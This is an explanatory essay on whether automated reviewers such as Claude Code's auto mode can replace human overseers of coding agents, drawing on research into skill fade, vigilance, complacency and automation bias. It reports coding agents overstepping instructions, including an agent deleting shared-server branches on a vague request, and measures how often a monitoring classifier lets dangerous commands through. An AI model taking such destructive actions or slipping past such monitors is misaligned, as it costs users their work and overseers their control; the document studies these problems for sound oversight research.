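# Whether AI stand-ins can replace human overseers without losing the oversight they provide

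## What an overseer does and what replacing one can mean

AI coding agents are programs in which a language model writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Because some commands do damage, most agents ask the user to approve or refuse a risky step before taking it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's files). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names fitted a pattern. Ordinary permission prompts would have required the user to approve or refuse that command. Anthropic has since built auto mode, a setting in which a second language model reviews commands in the user's place. It designed that model to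 block a deletion like this one, because the request was vague, the loss would be permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in current versions of the product start in auto mode unless a user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 207 of them, the agent had done harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack, and 39% of those 207 involved deletions. Where the outcome is known, 40% of the losses could not be fully recovered. People tend to post about losses they cannot undo, so these shares do not measure how often agents destroy things in ordinary use.

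An overseer is a person responsible for noticing when a system goes wrong, with the power to stop it, correct it or take over from it. A stand-in is an automated system that does an overseer's or operator's job while that person is absent, busy or removed. Whether a stand-in can do the job without losing the protection depends on everything the job involves, of which clicking yes or no is only the visible part.

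### The jobs inside oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular purpose. "Deliberate" means an organisation has given somebody the role and trained them for it, so a bystander who happens to spot a fault does not count. One or more people monitor what the system does and produces, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

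This wording excludes a program that approves commands from human oversight, however well it performs, because no human is acting. But the test of effectiveness can be applied to a program as well as a person. The label therefore does little to settle whether a program can replace an overseer, and it is more useful to look at what an overseer does. The framework names two basic processes, monitoring and intervention. Dividing these by what the person does gives six jobs.

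**Detecting errors.** Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until there are enough to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and read them correctly. Permission prompts often don't provide the cues. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt shows a command but not its effect, so an ordinary-looking command to build a program can run a malicious component that reads the user's login key.

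**Judging independently.** An overseer judges for themselves whether an action is right instead of adopting the system's view. The command to delete the branches may have been technically correct and still not what the user wanted. In other settings the overseer judges fairness, as when a hiring system ranks applicants consistently by a criterion that nobody should use.

**Stopping.** This takes authority and a means of intervening that works in time.

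**Taking over.** When the machine fails or reaches its limits, someone has to tidy the branches by hand or fly the aircraft. This requires situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

**Revising the standard.** After an agent deletes something it shouldn't have, a team might bar agents from the shared server, or a developer might retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues assign such changes to a "systemic" layer of oversight, which covers many cases over days or weeks and is meant to prevent the next harm.

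**Answering for the outcome.** Someone has to explain the missing branches to colleagues. An overseer can be given this job without being able to do the others. Gaube and colleagues note that organisations sometimes shift the blame for a failure onto an overseer who had the responsibility but no real ability to prevent it.

Holding the post does not guarantee doing any of this well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for instance) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). A developer approving the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon has the causal power but may lack the other three.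 Software has the advantage of not getting tired, but its weak point is epistemic access, since auto mode's reviewing model sees only the user's typed messages and the agent's commands.

### Three substitutions

A machine can take over an operator's work, leaving the operator to supervise the machine. Faas and colleagues staged this change in workshops with computer scientists and psychologists. A language model graded student answers, a task the participants would otherwise have done themselves, and they had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many went through every test one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. On paper, such a supervisor keeps all six jobs, but they get less practice at the task and follow it from further away.

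A machine can also replace one checker among several. In some breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every X-ray, and software can replace one of them. A second reader is there to catch what the first misses, so the software's accuracy on its own is not enough to show that the swap is safe. If the software and the remaining radiologist miss the same tumours, the second reading adds little. A coding agent's user is usually the only checker, so replacing that user leaves no person checking when the agent acts.

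A stand-in can also be an imitator, built to predict or copy a particular overseer's decisions rather than apply written rules. The first difficulty is that the past decisions it learns from may not show what the overseer wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, points out that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and are not in themselves evidence that the user wants the same decision made for them in the future. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. A program that approved everything would agree with those users 97% of the time but would never stop a dangerous command.

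Auto mode partly applies rules that Anthropic wrote, which are the same for everybody by default, and partly guesses at a particular person's wishes, because it has to work out whether this user authorised this action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action.

| Job | Machine operates, person supervises | Machine replaces one of two checkers | Imitator supplies the absent person's verdict |
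|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Person, now watching instead of doing | Machine and remaining person | Machine |
| Judging independently | Person, often after seeing the machine's answer | One human judgment fewer | No fresh human judgment |
| Stopping | Person | Remaining person, unless the machine can clear cases alone | Machine |
| Taking over | Person, with less practice | Remaining person | Person, if the machine hands back |
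| Revising the standard | Person | People, with one fewer seeing the cases | Nobody, until someone reviews the verdicts |
| Answering for the outcome | Person | Remaining person and the organisation | Person or organisation, for verdicts no person gave |

### Catches, misses and false alarms

Checking, the part of oversight that finds errors before they cause harm, is the easiest part to measure. The catch rate is the share of dangerous or wrong items that a checker stops, and the miss rate is the share of those items that it lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of *harmless* items that it stops.

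*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, each deciding on six harmless and six malicious ones. In one scenario, the user has said that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks permission to send the auditor that file. One group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the pending step. Another group of 20 saw the user's original restriction, the file's history and a sentence stating the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one.

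| | Conventional prompt | Assembled evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 54 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Catch rate | 45% | 76% |
| Miss rate | 55% | 24% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 120 | 17 of 120 |
| False alarm rate | 8% | 14% |

Reviewers with better evidence caught more unsafe requests but also refused more harmless ones. The two rates need to be read together, because a checker could catch every unsafe request by refusing everything, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything. The number of false alarms per catch also depends on how common unsafe requests are. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe. If only 10 in 1,000 were, a checker with the rates in the right-hand column would stop about 8 unsafe requests and 140 harmless ones. Interruptions on that scale take time and also reduce safety, since people who face many harmless requests begin to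 approve by habit, which is known as approval fatigue.

### Compared with what?

A stand-in's catch rate is informative only when compared with what the stand-in replaces, which could be no checking, checking as people actually do it, or careful checking.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. In those sessions, nothing stops a dangerous command unless the agent itself declines to run it, so an AI stand-in that stops even a few is an improvement if users can tolerate its false alarms.

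To test how well people check commands in practice, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gave no false alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode. The testers also worked in a test environment where their own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at home. Still, these limitations would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole 75-point gap. The software developer Simon Willison drew attention to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode would have let through.

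That 11% amounts to 116 commands. A tester who read every prompt and refused 19 dangerous commands out of 20 would have let through about half as many, so the software would far outperform the testers as they behaved but do worse than such a tester. The study did not measure how well a careful reader would do, and it would be a mistake to assume near-perfection. Hossain and colleagues come closest to measuring this, with reviewers who knew that reviewing was their task. Even with the assembled evidence, those reviewers approved 7 of the 40 unsafe requests whose fault was visible in the request itself. The experiment was small and not preregistered, and its requests were different from Anthropic's, so its 76% is not directly comparable with auto mode's 89%.

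The case for careful human review is stronger where the danger depends on what the user meant. Software has to infer whether "clean up old branches" included the shared server, which the person who typed it already knows. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, 17% got through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that for somebody who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

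In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The sample was not representative, and the answers are self-reports, which if anything probably overstate how careful the respondents are. Even conscientious developers thus check some things carefully and not others. A change of default adds a checker for developers who had been approving actions without looking closely, but removes one for developers who had been reading each command, unless they switch back. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

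## How operators lose skill when a machine does the work

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, which assumes that people who leave routine commands to software can still judge an unusual one. The classic reason to doubt this comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where operators who had once controlled a process by hand now watched a computer control it.

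### Why practice disappears where it matters

Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to automate the job. The designer automates the predictable parts and leaves the operator the parts that proved too hard. The operator now has to watch the machine and, when it fails or meets conditions it cannot handle, diagnose the problem and take over. But the operator stayed in practice by doing the routine work. The more reliable the machine is, the less often the operator does the job, and then only when something has already gone wrong. These situations call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Instead, the operator is out of practice, and correcting their own clumsy control adds to the work.

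Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Bainbridge describes it first in manual control. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgment of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the plant like a beginner. This also makes faults harder to find, because when the output swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own overcorrection.

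To diagnose a problem, operators must know how the process behaves well enough to devise a strategy for a situation that no manual covers. People recall such knowledge more easily the more often they use it. To illustrate this, Bainbridge asks her readers to think of a subject they passed an exam in at school and have not thought about since.

Some operators will never have had the knowledge. Bainbridge argues that people develop it only by using it and seeing whether it works, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Most of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had previously run plants by hand. The new systems were "riding on their skills", as she put it, and later generations of operators would not have those skills.

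Operators may feel the loss themselves. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless a manager was present. She took this as a sign of how much it matters to people to know they could take over if they had to.

Her paper supports its argument with a selection of earlier studies and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. Researchers have to test the same people before and after to show that a skill has faded, and compare people who learned with the machine to people who learned without it to show that the skill was never acquired, but few studies do either well.

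### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a stored route.

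To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots fly on autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display showing which control movements to make), and then by hand using only the basic instruments. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised without any of these systems. Most nevertheless kept to their assigned courses and altitudes. The pilots did worst in the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing. Without the flight director, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 with it. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text reverses them. An automatic throttle also helped hold the speed on the flights with the flight director, so the gap does not measure lost skill alone.

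Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently. All but one could tune the equipment, and all but one reached the beacon, so they still remembered how to operate it. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what had to happen next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

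The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would normally have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading |
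| False airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many failed to identify it or did so only after the aircraft had strayed. In the airspeed case, where no cockpit instrument gave a correct reading, half the pilots triggered the stall warning four or more times, and one triggered it 13 times. The pilots' ability as overseers to detect a fault therefore held up better than their ability to diagnose it and take over.

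Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots had flown before they relied on automation, and no comparison group that had flown without it, so the pilots might have made some of the errors anyway. Disuse alone also does not easily explain why pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better with the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

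An older experiment makes it more plausible that skills fade. Casner and colleagues recount that in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and picturing the aircraft's position. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot who supervises a flight computer could stay in practice by mentally checking its work.

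Casner and colleagues asked pilots in a simulator, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts more often had nothing to do with the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation). The researchers think these pilots may have lost the habit of following the flight when the computer navigates. But they recorded the thoughts and the errors on the same day, so distraction that day could produce the same correlation.

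The results support Bainbridge on diagnosis more than on manual control. The pilots mostly kept the fine handling skills that she expected to deteriorate, perhaps because they had once learned them thoroughly. Casner and colleagues warn that this may not be true of pilots whose early training puts less emphasis on hand flying.

### The colonoscopy dispute

Medical research includes the before-and-after measurements that the pilot study lacked. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the body with a flexible camera) looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

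Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which the same doctors worked with or without it depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared their unaided examinations in the three months before and after the software was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

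Other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the software on. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

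The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though chance could explain the men's decline. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

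Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors probably had not lost a skill. They had been practising for almost 28 years on average, and the second period lasted three months. When discussing other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a period, which also counts against skill fade. They favour the explanation that doctors who have come to rely on the software are less motivated and less focused when it is off. Such a lapse of attention could go away much faster than a lost ability could come back.

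*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to record than adenomas because it needs no laboratory result. The levels in the two countries are therefore not comparable, but the changes are still of interest.

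| Endoscopists | Unaided, before | With software | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed worse after the software was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but that difference nearly disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The trial has limits as evidence against skill loss. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones were also gaining ordinary practice over many months, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The software also did not help that group find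 more polyps, so its members may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so any loss may be temporary and confined to the period of use. A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched examinations from a hospital that had installed software in half its examination rooms. Doctors there worked both with and without the software, much as in Poland, yet detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software.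 Ordinary improvement over three years could also have hidden a modest loss.

None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software for a long period and then tested them unaided. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

### Learning with the machine from the start

The pilots and most of these doctors had learned their work before the automation arrived, but Bainbridge worried about later generations, who start with it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with programmers. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python programming library that was new to all of them. One group had an AI assistant and the other did not. Everyone completed two coding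 tasks and then took a quiz on what they had learned.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to the summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The blog Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is substantial after two tasks, and the difference was largest on the debugging questions. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

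One likely reason is that programmers who used the assistant had fewer mistakes to learn from. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that the programmers without it ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them grasp how the library works. This fits Bainbridge's view that people build such knowledge by acting and seeing the result. How programmers used the assistant also seems to matter. InfoQ reports scores of 65% or higher among those who asked it conceptual questions and below 40% among those who had it write the code. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who were struggling or less interested may have been the ones who delegated.

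The experiment concerns a skill that did not form, and did not test whether an experienced programmer's skill fades. Participants used one library and took a quiz right after the tasks, so the gap might close or widen with a few weeks of use. The experiment also did not test whether participants would miss more faults in an agent's work, although finding those faults requires reading and debugging code.

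Other work from 2026 gives little reason to dismiss the result, but does not show how far it extends. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI help improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unaided ability flat or reduced, with large differences depending on how people interact with the AI. The paper argues that nobody is in a position to know whether AI is eroding learning at scale, because the experiments that can measure learning are small, and usage data from AI products covers huge numbers of people but shows only what they get done with help.

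Developers give mixed accounts of how AI affects their skills. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of how AI is changing the work of junior developers, most participants described learning with AI as shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, questions about how to write a piece of code no longer reached senior colleagues, because the AI had already answered them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, found more positive accounts. Many said they had taken on work that was previously beyond their reach and learned new skills in the process. Both findings could be true of different people, or of the same people at different tasks. But completing a harder project with AI does not show that a developer could find a fault in it that the AI cannot.

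### When losing a skill does no harm

Losing a skill may do no harm if nobody needs it any more. The pilots navigated badly by radio beacon, but on an ordinary flight the computer navigates. Similarly, if detection software is always on, it may not matter that a doctor finds fewer adenomas without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) supports this view. It reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which detection improved with the software whatever the doctor's skill.

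On this view, the important comparison is between how well the person and the machine do together and how well the person did before. The Polish figures are less reassuring by that measure. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, against 28.4% before they had it. The difference could be chance, and the same confounders apply. Still, the software can only mark what the doctor brings into view. If doctors search less carefully because they have it, part of its benefit only makes up for the less careful search.

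The reply also assumes that the person will never have to step in. Sometimes a designer can arrange this. Bainbridge notes that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically, and nobody needs the skill to rescue the process. An aircraft can't safely shut itself down in flight. Coding agents fall between the two. Refusing a command does little harm, but once an agent has deleted the wrong branches, somebody has to know the project well enough to repair it.

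Even a person who never takes over may have to judge whether the machine is right, which can take much of the same skill as doing the work. How much depends on the task. Most people can tell when a calculator's answer is absurd even if they can't do long division, but finding a subtle bug in an AI-written program takes the debugging and code-reading skills in which Shen and Tamkin found a deficit. Anthropic, whose researchers ran that experiment, accepts that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

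Operators who keep their old skill may still be unable to supervise the machine. Bainbridge points out that companies often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because human judgment was not good enough.

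The reply therefore holds only for people who neither take over from the machine nor judge its work, and such people are no longer overseers. If an organisation still relies on someone to do either, their loss of skill is a drawback of the automation. By Bainbridge's reasoning, this drawback may be greatest with the most reliable machines, because their operators get the least practice. It may also take time to appear. A company that tries out a stand-in today will mostly be testing it alongside people who learned the work by hand, so the trial will not show how their successors would cope.

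## Why people watching a reliable machine miss its failures

A supervisor who has kept every skill can still miss a failure, because noticing one also takes attention. In the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and researchers building on his experiments have since found several separate reasons why watchers miss things.

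### Attention declines over a watch

Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report its rare jumps of two steps at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments with many other tasks, this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

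*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. A watcher may become worse at telling a signal from its background (a loss of sensitivity), may want stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), or may have stopped looking for a while. Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions, one attributing the decline to lost sensitivity and the other to a stricter criterion. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts. A stricter criterion should reduce both correct detections and false alarms, but people make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so only detections can fall,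 which looks like lost sensitivity. The review accepts that this happens but argues that it doesn't justify dismissing every loss of sensitivity.

The dispute matters for oversight because each explanation calls for a different remedy. A checker with a stricter criterion has seen something odd and let it pass, so it might help to make stopping the machine easier and less embarrassing. That wouldn't help a checker whose mind was elsewhere. That checker needs a break or an alarm.

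Watching a pointer is also duller than most supervision. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours. They missed signals throughout, but their performance hardly declined. A developer reading varied requests from a coding agent may therefore tire less than Mackworth's volunteers did. The developer could still miss more problems when requests come quickly, because people detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

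### Steady machines get less attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people supervising a machine while doing other work. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed at one level, high or low, for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

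Automation complacency means checking a machine too rarely because it has usually been right. After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changeable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either routine. The difference therefore came from how people divided their attention between several tasks, not from how long they had been watching.

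Some neglect of a steady machine is reasonable. A person with three tasks has to put their attention where it is most useful, and 20 uneventful minutes are evidence that the machine can manage. The neglect becomes complacency when the person checks less often than the danger justifies. How often they should check depends on how much harm a missed failure would do, which uneventful minutes don't show. Someone who uses a coding agent to free up time for other work is in much the same position as the participants who had to fly the aircraft.

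### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also miss things because they are rare, whether or not a machine is involved. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, and missed it more often when few of the images contained one. This low-prevalence effect worries people who run baggage checks and cancer screening, where almost every image is harmless.

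Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, measured how often people miss rare items, using millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so the gap may reflect both unfamiliarity and low expectations. A real overseer would have both problems. For example, cancer appears in about 0.5% of screening mammograms (breast X-rays), but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

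People who rarely find a target usually also make fewer false alarms. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that this suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target, and that people also stop searching sooner when they have found nothing in an image. Both habits save time and are usually harmless, because there is usually nothing to find. They may have contributed to the low catch rate among Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who each saw a single planted command among ordinary prompts.

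### A second checker may do less

People tend to put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second checker could see that the first made almost no errors. Over time, the second checkers inspected less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

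*Lean back or lean in?* reports an experiment in which a robot arm seemed to inspect first. Forty-two students searched the same 320 pictures of circuit boards, which contained 96 defects. One group worked alone. The other received pictures with defects already marked, supposedly by the robot, which was only a prop. The marks were complete for the first 240 pictures, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 were unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85%), and students working with the robot found 3.3 (66%).

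The students with the robot did not visibly slack off. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the picture the student examined and for how long. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each picture and took about the same time. The researchers think the students with the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If so, a log showing that a reviewer opened every file and spent a normal amount of time on it would not prove that the reviewer had checked them.

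The result is statistically fragile. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it slightly above the conventional limit of 0.05. The low-prevalence effect, rather than loafing, could also explain the gap, because students working alone had been finding defects from the start, whereas the others saw no unmarked defect in their first 240 pictures.

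Other experiments with machine partners have had mixed results. *Lean back or lean in?* describes one in which Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags alone or with a partner. Those with a robot partner performed as well as they did alone, although they tended to report less effort. *Idle Minds* reports a series of experiments on teams of people and AI, in which the effect on loafing varied with the conditions. The evidence that people try less hard behind a reliable human colleague does not yet show that they do the same behind a machine.

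### When the machine offers an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the machine gave no prompt (errors of omission).

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists with 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each scan a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, and saw a suggested category they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. They made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

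| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, all three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that examined only those cases could not have told its beginners from its experts. When the suggestions were wrong, even the experts gave the right category less than half the time. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* that inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that wrongly made a scan look more suspicious.

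The table compares good advice with bad, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. A more recent experiment by a group at the University of Nottingham included that comparison. It used 60 mammograms, and the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The median reader caught 39% of the cancers the AI missed (five or six of the 14), compared with 71% (about ten) when reading without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not flagged them.

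Nearly half of the AI's verdicts in that test were wrong, which would be a terrible record for a real product. The 32-point fall therefore measures how one missed prompt affects a reader, but it is a poor guide to how many cancers a clinic would miss. It may understate the effect of each missed prompt, since readers who see fewer errors have more reason to trust the software.

Correct prompts can also help. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI support. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that with this support they spent longer looking at the lesions and examined less of the rest of the breast. The software seems to have directed their attention much as in Nottingham, but here it more often pointed to the right place.

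The value of such advice depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose software misses one cancer in ten, and each miss lowers readers' chance of finding that cancer by 32 percentage points. Averaged over all cancers, the loss is 3.2 points. Readers would still find more cancers if correct prompts raised their chance of finding the other cancers by an average of more than about 3.6 points. This calculation leaves out false alarms, and the 32-point figure comes from a single experiment.

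There is also some doubt about how common automation bias is among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or did not appear. The survey suggests that many participants may have had no incentive to check the machine's output.

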